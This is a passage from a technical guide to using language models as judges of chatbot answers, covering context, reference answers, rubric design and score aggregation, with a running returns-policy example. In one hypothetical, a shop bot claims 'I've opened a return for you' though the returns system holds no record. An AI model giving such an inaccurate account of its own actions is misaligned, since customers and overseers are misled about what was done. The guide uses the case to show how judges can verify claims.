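When only the raters received context, the responses stayed the same, so any change came from the raters. The judges' favorite changed in all three pairs and people's in none, so the number of pairs where they picked the same winner fell from two to one. They agreed on all three winners once the models writing the responses had the context too. People rated only 100 queries per pair, so chance could explain some of this. Still, judges can come to agree more with each other without agreeing more with people.

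The study does not directly test whether context brings judges' ratings closer to those of humans. Its only correlations between judges' and humans' ratings come from a side experiment on how well GPT-4o's answers suited different kinds of users. Gemini 1.5 Pro's ratings correlated with people's at 0.65 for age groups, 0.53 for cultures and 0.28 for economic situations. Each correlation is based on 25 queries, and the study reports none for a judge without context.

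Some of the gain in agreement may also come from the judges' instructions rather than the added facts. Malaviya and colleagues told the judges to check each follow-up answer in turn and prefer the response that satisfied more of them. A shared checklist makes raters' judgments more alike, whatever is on it. The checklist probably also explains why the judges' ties fell from 6–8% to under 1%, while people's ties became more common in five of six comparisons.

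### Answers that depend on documents

There is direct evidence that showing a judge the source document brings it closer to human labels. Kumar and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 1,100 claims that people had marked as supported or unsupported by a document. The judges' balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 when they saw only the claim, barely better than guessing, and between 0.775 and 0.795 when they also saw the document. Opus without the document did far worse than Gemini with it, though Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much.

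One example shows why a stronger model doesn't solve the problem. A user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information to answer. The judge was given only this reply and found no fault in three separate runs, understandably, since the reply sounds careful and honest. When the judge was also given the passages, it identified one that gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

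A judge that isn't shown the source can also flag too many correct sentences. Without the article, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 93% of the incorrect sentences in news summaries but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged only 31% of the correct ones, though it missed slightly more errors.

Giving the judge only part of the context can be worse than giving it none. On short answers to factual questions, the same judge wrongly flagged 20% of correct answers when it was given only the answer, 54% when it was also given the question, and 15% when the supporting text was added. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the question led the judge to recall its own answer and compare the response with that. The prompts also differed in wording, so this explanation is uncertain.

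The judge may not need the whole source document. On 166 answers, Kumar and colleagues gave it only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text. It still found 98% as many errors as with the full source, though false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. Numbering the sentences of the full source and requiring a citation for every complaint cut false alarms to 2.88. In a separate test, asking the judge to restate a long source before judging made it less accurate. The counts of errors found are less certain than the result on 1,100 claims, because a small language model decided which complaints matched errors people had marked.

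Showing the judge documents helps more on some tasks than on others. Balanced accuracy rose only from 0.614 to 0.639 on dialogue and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents. On translations out of English, adding the source text reduced the share of errors found by 7 to 11 points.

Even with the right document, the judge has to know what to check first. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, built ContextualJudgeBench, a test with 2,000 pairs of responses to requests that come with source material. The correct choice follows a fixed order of priorities:

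1. If one response declines to answer, decide whether the source contains an answer.
2. If both responses answer, prefer the one that the source supports.
3. If the source supports both equally, prefer the more complete one.
4. If they are equally complete, prefer the more concise one.

Some of the pairs come from human ratings. For the others, a model wrote a deliberately flawed response or damaged a good one. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and had to choose correctly both times, so guessing would score 25%.

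The best of 20 judges, OpenAI's o1, scored 55.3%. It was good at recognizing that a question was answerable (96.0%) and finding the better-supported answer to a question (84.4%). But when the source did not contain the answer, it correctly preferred the refusal only 48.4% of the time. When judging which answer to a question was more concise, it scored 15.3%. That is below chance, so it must have been choosing the longer answer fairly consistently. Accuracy generally fell as the source got longer. These models are now old, and the low scores partly reflect how Xu and colleagues ordered their priorities, which another developer might do differently.

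Much of the difficulty remained even when Xu and colleagues told judges exactly which criterion to apply, and scores improved only a little. GPT-4o checked six judges' explanations and classified many correct choices as based on the wrong criterion. Counting only the correct choices based on the right criterion lowered accuracy by about 20 points. A shop that adds its returns policy to the prompt should therefore also test the judge on questions the policy doesn't cover, where the bot should answer that it can't tell.

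### Background knowledge and unusual policies

Human raters also bring general knowledge that a judge may lack, especially about recent events and slang. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 judges' labels of user requests as safe or unsafe with human labels. One set contained 194 English requests that depended on words or events from after July 2024. Adding a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06. F1 combines the share of unsafe requests that a judge flags with the share of its flags that are correct. With the explanations, Command A and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model became competitive with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

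The same kind of help made no consistent difference on 779 items in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, although about half of them were designed to require local knowledge. Alloula and colleagues think most of the judges had already learned the terms in training. In support of this, judges changed their verdicts more often when a request contained rare words, and they changed about twice as many verdicts on the recent English requests as on the multilingual ones. A glossary of new product names may therefore help the shop's judge, but a definition of "refund" will not.

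A policy in the prompt may have little effect if it conflicts with what the judge learned in training. When Alloula and colleagues removed their safety policy from the prompt, accuracy changed by no more than about 0.02, apparently because the judges were already applying similar standards of their own. The researchers then substituted policies with different rules. One classed every mention of self-harm as safe and every mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another classed any mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, even a neutral one. On the multilingual set, the judges needed to change over 15% of their verdicts to follow the new policies, but changed only about 5%.

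The judges had not simply misunderstood the rules. When the same policies asked for "class 1" or "class 2" instead of "safe" or "unsafe", the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. Most of them also had no trouble applying an absurd rule that only ball sports were unsafe. A 30-day returns policy doesn't conflict with any strong habit, so the shop's judge will probably follow it. The developers can check by changing "30" to "60" in the policy and seeing whether the judge now accepts the bot's answer.

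### What to leave out

Irrelevant context can make a judge less accurate. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the right source with a document of similar length from another item, Gemini raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 with no source and 7.5 with the right one. Irrelevant material did much less harm when the right source was also there. Mixing that source with up to ten other documents lowered the share of errors found by only 2 to 5 points.

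Alloula and colleagues saw almost no harm when they shuffled their explanations so that each request came with the wrong one. The difference may come from the task. A judge can easily ignore the definition of a word that isn't in the request, but if it has to check an answer against the wrong document, it will find nothing there to support the answer. Returning the wrong policy page is therefore a more serious mistake than returning a few extra pages. Even correct material can mislead the judge, as a reference answer sometimes does when many different answers would be acceptable.

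The prompt should also leave out the name of the model that wrote the response, and any label such as "new version". These aren't evidence about the response, and they can lead the judge to rate the model's reputation instead. *The Culture Within* kept the model's name from its human raters for the same reason. This is an exception to the working rule if the shop's raters did see the name. Adding the name to the judge's prompt might then raise agreement, but only by reproducing the raters' bias, so it would be better to collect new labels from raters who aren't shown the name.

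Other people's opinions are riskier, because they look like evidence. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) tested their effect on judges. A model answered a question, read the views of six invented peers, who were all correct, all wrong or evenly split, and answered again. Judges then rated the second answer on a 5-point scale, once without the peers' views and once with them. Because the answer was the same both times, any systematic difference in ratings had to come from the judge.

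The peers' views shifted the ratings, but in different directions for different judges. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Mistral 7B rated answers higher when it saw correct peers and lower when it saw wrong ones. Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 mini did the opposite, and Qwen2.5 7B's ratings hardly changed. Averaging over these judges could hide most of the effect. Guerra and colleagues did not collect human ratings, so we can't tell which judges moved closer to them. Most of the judges were also small models. Still, two systems could receive different scores because the judge read the discussion behind one answer and not the other.

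Guerra and colleagues compare the problem to clinical trials, where clinicians often assess patients without knowing which treatment each one received. They suggest that a judge first rate the answer without the discussion, then read the discussion and report whether the score changes. The same caution applies to earlier scores from other raters or judges. Seeing a score can influence people too, so the raters in *Tiny Moves* saw neither each other's labels nor the judge's.

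The record of an agent's actions is hard to handle because it often mixes facts with opinions. An error message from a returns system is evidence of what happened, but the developer can remove another bot's remark that "this answer looks right", which is only an opinion.

### When the judge should gather its own evidence

Sometimes the developer can't put the decisive evidence in the prompt, because it is in a database record, a live web page or the result of running code. The verdict may also depend on an outside fact, such as whether a drug dose matches current prescribing information. As You and colleagues note, a judge without reliable knowledge of such a fact relies on its own assumptions, and may penalize a correct answer because it is unfamiliar.

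A judge with tools can look for the missing evidence. It runs a check, adds the result to what it has already found, and then either runs another check or gives its verdict. If the bot wrote that it had opened a return, the judge could look up the order number in the returns system. The developer can fix the sequence of checks in advance or let the judge choose each one based on the last result. A fixed sequence is easier to repeat and is probably enough for the shop, where the same two or three lookups would settle most disputes.

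You et al. compared five tool-using judges on three benchmarks and found uneven gains. The benchmarks mainly tested which response people prefer, so the judges may have had few chances to benefit from outside evidence. When the developer already knows which document applies, pasting it into the prompt is simpler, and everyone who reruns the test gets the same evidence. Tools make more sense when the evidence differs for every item or exists only after someone runs the code.

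A judge that looks things up can also find the wrong version of a document. If it searches for the returns policy today, it may find one that took effect after the conversation, so the search needs a date as well. The judge may find evidence that the human raters never saw. Suppose the raters passed "I've opened a return for you" because it sounded right, but the judge fails it because the returns system has no record of the request. Measured agreement falls even though the judge is correct. Before counting such a case against the judge, the developer should show the evidence to a rater and ask for a new label.

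## When does a reference answer help?

A reference answer shows the judge what a good response to one question contains. A source document such as the shop's returns policy can settle every question about returns, but someone has to write a separate reference for each question. For the headphones, the reference might be "The deadline was October 10, 2026, so you can no longer return them."

With a reference, the judge no longer has to know the answer. Suppose a question asks for the 2023 lease expense of a company that leases telephones for two years from April 1, 2023, paying $3,000 at the start of the lease and $9,000 at the end of each year. Without a reference, the judge has to know that accounting rules let the company spread the cost of such a low-cost lease evenly, and then calculate $21,000 / 2 × 9/12 = $7,875. If it doesn't know the rule, a response of $3,000 (the amount paid in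 2023) looks reasonable. If it has the reference, it only has to compare the response with $7,875.

Judges tend to be too generous when they have no reference answer. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judges rated single responses without a reference, and their scores bunched near the top of the scale, apparently because most responses look good in isolation. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found that judges marked too many incorrect answers as correct in all three languages tested. In the most affected settings, adding the reference flipped as many as 85% of the correct-or-incorrect verdicts. On a subset with human labels, the changes generally brought the judges' verdicts closer to the human ones.

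### Questions the judge can't answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested this explanation by checking whether each judge could answer the questions itself. Finance professionals wrote BFF-Bench, a set of 160 business and finance questions with worked solutions, including the telephone lease question. Each question took about an hour to write and check. The researchers added 40 math and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and had six models answer all 200. Three people then labeled each of the 1,200 responses as correct, incorrect or "not sure". The researchers dropped the 14% of responses that had no clear verdict.

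Five of the six models also served as judges. Each judged the responses with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, and with the human-written one. The table gives Cohen's kappa between each model's judgments and the human labels for single responses.

| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Own | Human | Could not answer: no reference | Own | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
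| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a human-written reference, the judges did little better than chance on questions they could not answer. Having the judge write its own answer first did not help much, because that answer was usually wrong.

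The mix of correct and incorrect responses probably differs between the two halves of the table, which may be why GPT-4o's kappa with a human reference is higher on the questions it got wrong. A second test avoids this difference because every item paired one correct response with one incorrect response. In that test, GPT-4o's kappa without a reference was 0.78 on questions it could answer and 0.30 on questions it could not. With the human reference, the values were 0.92 and 0.83.

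A good reference can make up for a weaker judge. Over all the single responses, Qwen 2.5 7B had a kappa of 0.63 with human references, while the much larger GPT-4o had 0.52 with its own references and 0.47 with none. But on pairs, Qwen with human references and GPT-4o with its own had almost the same F1 score (0.85 and 0.86).

The raters saw the same references as the judges and had instructions to grade "as if the reference is correct", so raters and judges could agree closely even if a reference was wrong.

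All five judges date from 2024. A current model could answer more of these questions, so it would probably gain less from the references. The same weakness should still appear on questions that are hard for it.

### Telling the judge how to use the reference

Most requests to a chatbot, unlike finance questions, don't have one right answer. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested references on more open-ended requests. The 11 judges were open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2, Mistral and GLM-4 families. They chose the better of two responses on 1,385 items from five human-labeled datasets covering instruction following, conversation and summarization. GPT-4o wrote the references. Accuracy is the share of items on which the judge picked the response that people preferred, averaged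 over both orders of presentation.

| Prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt, no reference | 72.3% |
| More detailed prompt, no reference | 73.7% |
| Plain prompt with a reference inserted | 74.0% |
| Instruction to pick the response closer to the reference | 77.7% |
| Detailed prompt with instructions on using the reference | 79.1% |

Adding a reference gained less than two points when the prompt only labelled it "a reference output generated by a strong AI assistant" and didn't explain how to use it. The best prompt includes instructions to check facts against the reference and to "compare how closely an output matches this successful Reference Output". The fairest baseline for it is the detailed prompt without a reference, which scored 73.7%, because that prompt already includes the same advice about accuracy and brevity. Compared with that baseline, the reference and its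 instructions together added 5.4 points.

Weak judges gained most from a reference answer. Mistral 7B rose from 61.2% with the detailed prompt and no reference to 69.6% with one, while Llama 3.1 70B barely changed (85.6% to 85.9%) and Qwen 2.5 14B got slightly worse (83.3% to 82.4%). GPT-4o, using references it had written, rose from 86.8% to 87.6%.

Adding more references barely improved accuracy. Shi and colleagues had each judge decide once per reference and took a majority vote. Accuracy was 81.4% with one reference from a leading model, 82.2% with three and 82.3% with five, though using five required five times as many calls as using one.

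The quality of the reference matters more for a strong judge. On four of the datasets, Llama 3.1 70B gained 2.4 points from GPT-4o's references but only 0.2 from those of Tulu 2 7B, a much weaker model. Qwen 2.5 7B gained 2.5 and 2.1 points respectively. Tulu can probably answer few questions that Qwen can't, so a small judge may also benefit just from having another answer to compare with.

Better references helped even GPT-4o, though the evidence is weak. On 319 items designed to mislead judges, its accuracy rose from 86.8% to 88.4% after an expert rewrote 23 of the references. But the researchers chose those 23 from items that GPT-4o had gotten wrong, so the rewriting was unlikely to lower its score.

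### When the reference is wrong

Reference answers can contain mistakes. GPT-4 wrote the references for MT-Bench's math and reasoning questions, and Krumdick and colleagues found a wrong answer or invalid reasoning in 15 of the 40. One reference gave the area of a triangle as 0 when it is 3, so a judge that relies on it will mark every correct response wrong.

To measure the harm done by wrong references, they edited good references to make the final answer wrong but kept the style the same. They then compared five kinds of reference on questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, combining the verdicts of all five judges.

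| Reference | Kappa with human labels |
|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o's answer, checked by people | 0.61 |
| From an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Subtly wrong | 0.21 |

An unrelated reference did no harm, presumably because the judges could detect that it was irrelevant. A subtly wrong reference was much worse than no reference. GPT-4o's answers, once checked by a person, worked nearly as well as human-written references, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. A developer can therefore save time by having a model draft the references, as long as a person checks every one.

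The judges did not always follow a wrong reference, even though the prompt included the line "the reference answer is always correct". Some of these cases were reasoning errors, but in others the judge detected the mistake and graded the response correctly. Overriding the reference is a problem when the reference is right and what the judge learned in training is out of date, for example because a law has since changed. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), researchers replaced the correct name in a reference with an incorrect one and found that scores became unreliable whenever the reference contradicted what the judge had learned in training. The shop's developers can check for this in the same way as with the returns policy, by changing a date in a few references.

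*GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, has another useful check. Its three judges (GPT-oss-120b, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) receive the case, a reference solution and the essay to grade. They also grade three controls for each case: the reference solution itself, the solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. A judge that uses the reference properly will score the reference solution near the top and the other two near the bottom.

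### When many answers are good

Two excellent summaries of a news article may include different facts. Kumar and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a correct reference summary and asked it to find factual errors in other summaries. With only the reference, the model's balanced accuracy was 0.552, no better than the 0.565 it reached with neither reference nor article. Giving it the article improved its precision (the share of reported errors that were real), but adding the reference erased 82% of that gain. This is probably because the model counted facts missing from the reference as errors, even when they were in the article. A reference did help on questions with a single answer.

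This doesn't contradict the results of Shi and colleagues, whose judges did somewhat better on summaries with a reference (74.5%) than without one (71.0%). Those judges chose the better of two summaries overall, and a reference can show which points matter even if it doesn't list every true statement.

Asking a judge which response is closer to the reference is riskier than asking which is better. GPT-4o was 84.6% accurate when it had to pick the closer response, compared with 86.8% when it had no reference. A response that is better than the reference must differ from it, and a judge that measures only similarity will mark it down for the difference.

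Even for short factual answers, the prompt has to specify which differences from the reference matter. The best prompt in the 2026 study by Shi and colleagues discourages any content that goes beyond the reference. *MSQA* (2026), a multilingual test of factual questions, instead instructs its judge (Gemini 3.1 Pro) not to mark an answer wrong for extra information if the core answer is right. *Judging the Judges* (2024) instructs human raters to accept "December 20, in Paris" when the reference is "December 20", but to reject "December" as too vague. It also allows several references, and an answer only has to match one of them.

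Without such rules, a judge may be stricter than people. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions with official answers, a judge failed 10.8% of GPT-4o's responses that people had passed, and passed 0.9% that people had failed. Some of the rejected responses were consistent with the facts but not specific enough. The published counts give a kappa of about 0.74 between the judge and people, compared with 0.88 between two human raters. But a rater who followed the guidelines in *Judging the Judges* would also have rejected vague answers, so the judge and people may have disagreed about how specific an answer must be rather than about the law.

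*RevisEval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) creates a reference for each response instead of using a fixed one. A model revises the response being evaluated, and the improved version becomes the reference. This allows for many different good answers. But the revising model must still be able to produce the right answer, so the method seems better suited to judging writing quality than to checking difficult facts.

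### A reference, a list of facts, or neither

The best choice depends mainly on how much two good responses to the same question can differ.

| Task | What to give the judge |
|---|---|
| Short factual answer | A checked reference, with rules for extra and missing detail |
| Calculation or technical problem | A worked solution, with a note on whether other valid methods count |
| Advice or customer support | A list of facts that the response must contain, and of claims it must not make |
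| Summary of a document | The document, without a reference summary |
| Creative writing | Usually no reference, or one presented only as an example of good quality |

For the headphones question, the shop's list could require the date October 10, 2026 and a clear statement that the deadline has passed, and forbid any promise to accept the return. A response that also mentions the manufacturer's warranty would then pass, whereas a judge told to discourage anything beyond the reference answer might mark it down. The closest evidence on such lists comes from Kumar and colleagues, who varied four parts of the judge's prompt separately. Stating what the response had to do reduced false alarms the most, by 3.59 per error-free answer, but the whole increase in errors found came from including the source document. A list of facts therefore doesn't replace the policy when the bot may make claims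 nobody anticipated.

The evidence for creative writing is mixed. Shi and colleagues also used judges to choose training examples for two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The models did clearly better on coding and math when the judges had reference answers than when they didn't. On creative tasks, Llama still gained considerably from the references, but Qwen gained less.

Many developers can't write a reference for every item, and a judge that monitors live conversations will encounter questions that have no reference. Kranti and Vajjala recommend testing the judge on a sample with references before using it without them. The shop could write references for 50 typical questions and have the judge rate the answers twice, once with the references and once without. If adding the references changes many verdicts from pass to fail, the judge probably lacks the knowledge to rate those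 answers without them.

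## How should the rubric and the scoring scale be written?

Without a reference answer, the judge depends on the rubric for its standard of a good response. First drafts of a rubric often contain a line such as "The answer is helpful". The online shop's raters could apply that line because they had been briefed, but a judge without the briefing has no definition of "helpful" and may reward friendliness or length instead.

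To rewrite the line, the developers can ask what a rater would point to when defending a low score. For the headphones question, "helpful" might become four criteria:

1. The answer gives the correct deadline (30 days from delivery, or October 10, 2026).
2. It states the deadline as a date.
3. It addresses the cost of return shipping, which the customer is about to pay.
4. It is polite.

Each line checks one thing. If one line required the answer to be "correct and polite", a failing verdict would not show which requirement the answer failed. The first line also contains the fact, as a reference answer would.

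A specific criterion can still measure the wrong thing. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), judges rated explanations of why a request had been denied. When asked whether the stated reasons were true, they passed nearly every explanation. When asked whether changing the facts named in the explanation would get the request allowed, GPT-6 Luna rated advice that would work above advice that wouldn't about 97% of the time, compared with 92% for Gemma-4-31B, 67% for Qwen3.8-27B and 50% for guessing. A developer who cares about what happens to the customer should therefore ask about that outcome, and check that the chosen judge can assess it.

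Most criteria call for a yes or no, a level on an ordered scale, or a category such as "too short". Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested all three on 100 invented chatbot conversations, using *Autorubric*, their open-source framework for rubric-based judging, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. The judge's yes-or-no verdicts on factual accuracy matched the reference labels 87% of the time. On four criteria with ordered levels, such as helpfulness, it chose the same level as the reference label 38% to 58% of the time and came within one level 85% to 93% of the time. A language model wrote the reference labels, so these results are better evidence of the kinds of errors a judge makes than of how well it agrees with people.

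*ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark of 101 research requests with 2,593 human-written criteria, provides human evidence on partial credit. Nine annotators and three judges (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) checked 303 reports against the criteria. Agreement, measured as the average F1 over the possible verdicts, was 0.72 to 0.76 with two verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 when "partially satisfied" was added as a third. Some of that drop is expected, because matching one of three labels is harder than matching one of two. But "partially" is also vague, so a developer who keeps it should define it for each criterion.

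### Holistic or analytic, general or task-specific

A holistic rubric describes what a 1, a 3 or a 5 looks like overall, and the rater gives one score. With an analytic rubric, the rater judges each criterion separately. A general rubric applies to any question ("the deadline matches the policy in force"), while a task-specific one applies to a single question ("the deadline is October 10, 2026"). The two choices are independent, so a holistic rubric can be task-specific and an analytic one can be general.

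Task-specific criteria are easier to check, but somebody has to write them for every question. *ResearchRubrics* used 20 to 43 criteria per request, and three people worked on each set. General criteria cover questions nobody anticipated, including those from live customers. The shop could reasonably use general criteria for monitoring and task-specific ones for a fixed test set.

A judge that uses an analytic rubric to check one criterion at a time can miss faults in the response as a whole, such as a missing topic. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study in which judges with a detailed holistic rubric did better than judges that checked one criterion at a time on tasks that required a complete response.

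### Combining the verdicts

An analytic rubric produces a list of verdicts, and the developer usually needs one score. Suppose the bot gives one of these answers about the headphones:

- Friendly: "Happy to help! You have until November 9, 2026, and you'd need to pay for return shipping."
- Curt: "Too late. It was 30 days."

The friendly answer meets every criterion except giving the correct deadline, which is the only criterion the curt answer meets. The table shows how the two answers score under different rules.

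| Rule | Friendly | Curt | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of criteria met | 0.75 | 0.25 | Friendly |
| Weights of 5, 1, 1 and 1 | 0.38 | 0.63 | Curt |
| Same weights, but a wrong deadline scores 0 | 0 | 0.63 | Curt |
| Better on some criterion and worse on none | – | – | Undecided |

The shop's raters would prefer the curt answer, because they give a 1 to any answer with a wrong deadline. A judge could get all eight verdicts right and still disagree with the raters if the developers scored each answer by counting the criteria it met.

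*ResearchRubrics* uses weights from −5 to 5, with negative weights for faults. The score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$ and $m_i$ is 1 if the response satisfies it, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. For a fault, $m_i = 1$ means that the response has it. If the shop added "promises a return that the policy does not allow" with a weight of −5, the friendly answer would score (3 − 5)/8 = −0.25. Autorubric uses nearly the same formula but raises negative totals to 0.

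In a long rubric, a high weight isn't enough to make a criterion mandatory. *ResearchRubrics* calls criteria with weights of 4 or 5 mandatory and describes a response that misses one as fundamentally flawed. But if the positive weights for a request add up to 60, missing a criterion with a weight of 5 lowers the score by only about 8 points out of 100. A developer who wants these criteria to be strictly mandatory needs a separate rule that caps the score when a response misses one.

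The judge may also be unable to decide, for instance when it has no log of the bot's actions, and a forced yes or no would be a guess. Autorubric lets the judge abstain on a criterion. The developer chooses whether to leave that criterion out of the score, count it as zero, give partial credit or treat it as failed. Suppose a response earns 5 of 8 points, loses 1, and has 2 that the judge can't assess. It scores 0.83 if those 2 points are left out, 0.63 if they count as zero and 0.75 if they get half credit. Leaving them out is fair if the evidence was missing through no fault of the response, but it rewards a bot whose claims nobody can check.

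### Splitting a rubric can lower agreement

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared holistic and analytic rubrics on two tasks. It used GPT-4o (the November 2024 version) and Llama 3.1 70B as judges, and measured agreement between judge and human scores with Kendall's tau.

The first task was scoring school essays on three assignments. Trained raters had given each essay one overall score, and other raters had scored criteria such as organization and word choice. The second task was checking whether responses followed instructions. Three experts had rated five responses to each of 50 instructions. They gave each response an overall score from 1 to 5 and answered yes-or-no questions about individual requirements.

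The judges applied the analytic rubrics in three ways: scoring all the criteria in one call, scoring each criterion in its own call, or scoring each in its own call with three scored examples. For the essays, the third method also included background on how the students wrote and the raters scored. The table gives selected results.

| Judge and task | One call | Separate calls | Separate calls, examples and context |
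|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, word choice in argumentative essays | 0.439 | 0.452 | 0.554 |
| GPT-4o, content of essays about an excerpt | 0.652 | 0.610 | 0.676 |
| GPT-4o, instruction following | 0.167 | 0.464 | 0.471 |
| Llama, word choice in argumentative essays | 0.527 | 0.547 | 0.507 |
| Llama, content of essays about an excerpt | 0.648 | 0.680 | 0.694 |
| Llama, instruction following | 0.166 | 0.445 | 0.426 |

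With GPT-4o, the version with examples and context did best on all 13 essay criteria, though sometimes only slightly. Separate calls alone raised tau on word choice by only 0.013, so nearly all of the gain there came from the examples and context. Llama benefited less, and the examples and context lowered its agreement on word choice.

For instruction following, by contrast, asking each question in a separate call made a large difference, and adding examples made almost none. When one call contained all the questions, the judges answered yes to nearly all of them. Huynh and colleagues attribute this to something like confirmation bias, in which an early impression influences later answers. The examples probably did little because they came from other instructions, with different questions.

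Yet GPT-4o did better still when it gave a single overall score, which had a tau of 0.536 with the experts' overall scores. The 0.464 for separate calls isn't directly comparable, because Huynh and colleagues calculated it from GPT-4o's and the experts' yes-or-no answers. In a fairer test in an appendix, the share of questions that GPT-4o answered with yes had a tau of 0.474 with the experts' overall scores, so the single overall score was still better, but by a smaller margin.

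In the appendix comparison, the experts' own yes-or-no answers, converted to a share in the same way, had a tau of only 0.534 with their overall scores. GPT-4o's single score predicted the experts' overall opinion about as well as the experts' own checklists did. Much of the loss therefore comes from the checklist and how its answers are added up, so a better judge would not remove it.

One likely cause is the weighting, because scoring by the share of yes answers treats every requirement as equally important, while an expert may decide that one failure ruins the response, as the shop's raters do with a wrong deadline. The checklist may also cover different things from the overall score. For example, the raters who gave the argumentative essays overall scores had instructions to ignore spelling and grammar, but the analytic rubric for the same essays had a criterion for both.

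For the essays, Huynh and colleagues avoided weights by ranking one essay above another only if it was better on some criterion and worse on none. This rule can't order two essays if one is better organized and the other has better word choice. On the argumentative essays, GPT-4o's criterion scores combined this way had a tau of at most 0.401 with the human overall scores, compared with 0.437 for its single score. On the other two sets of essays, the best results were nearly equal (0.682 against 0.695, and 0.644 for both), so scoring criteria separately doesn't always reduce agreement with the human scores.

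A developer who has to match people's overall scores should probably ask the judge for an overall score, or learn the criteria's weights from human ratings. One who wants to know what to fix needs a separate verdict on each criterion. Asking for the separate verdicts and then the overall score in one call may also help. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, GPT-6 Luna's overall quality ratings separated working from failing advice better when the questions shared a call (0.94) than when each had its own (0.89), apparently because the judge had just considered whether the advice would work. In other cases, an early answer can bias later ones.

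Newer judges may also handle long rubrics better. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on nine sets of human-labeled items, both one criterion at a time and with the whole rubric in one call. Their main conclusions about the judges were the same either way. Judging criteria separately takes one request per criterion, though the cost rises much less than the number of requests.

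### Examples help more than elaboration

*ResearchRubrics* tested two ways to add detail to a terse rubric. With yes-or-no verdicts, adding a few short examples in brackets after a criterion, such as the name of a relevant study or policy, raised agreement with people by 1 to 3 points. Having a language model rewrite the criteria with extra qualifiers and examples of its own lowered agreement by 19 to 22 points, for instance from 0.760 to 0.564 on the reports by Gemini Deep Research.

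The study's design may explain part of that fall. If the annotators had judged the reports by the original criteria, a rewritten criterion could measure something slightly different, and the judge would score lower for applying it correctly. Such a mismatch is still a good reason not to let a model rewrite a rubric after people have used it. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) similarly found that clarifying rubrics without using human labels made judges agree more with one another but not with people.

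The prompt can also include scored responses as examples. In the Autorubric study, Gemini 3 Flash checked students' chemistry answers against 27 yes-or-no criteria. Adding five graded answers to the prompt raised its agreement with the teaching assistants from 78.0% to 80.7% of 819 verdicts. With the examples, 54 wrong verdicts became right, but 32 right ones became wrong.

Describing each score level has not reliably improved agreement with human raters. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2025) compared model judges given only the name of a criterion, such as "coherence", with judges given a definition and a description of every score. Over eight datasets, GPT-4 Turbo's Pearson correlation with human scores was 0.468 with the name and 0.469 with the full rubric. Llama 3 8B's correlation rose from 0.294 to 0.352, while Phi-3 Medium's fell. A large model presumably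 already understood coherence as the raters did.

Averaged over the judges, score descriptions still helped noticeably on two sets of short stories, where raters scored less familiar qualities such as surprise. They may also have made some judges less strict or less generous overall, a change that Pearson correlation doesn't measure.

Strictness is still a problem for current judges. In the *Decision Models* study, people gave English learners' essays a 4 or 5 in 36% of their ratings, but GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each did so in at most about 4%. Rounding half-points up inflates the human figure somewhat. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the human raters followed conventions missing from the judges' rubric. They suggest giving the judge a sample essay for each level, but have not yet tested this. For the shop, this would mean adding a real answer that earned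 a 3 and one that earned a 5.

### How long should the scale be?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They took 25 items from each of six benchmarks, which covered sentence similarity, toxicity, moral choices, common misconceptions, summaries and chatbot answers. Twelve graduate students scored all 150 items on all three scales, in random order. So did six language models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral 7B. The researchers compared the students' average score for each item with the models' average, using the absolute-agreement intraclass correlation.

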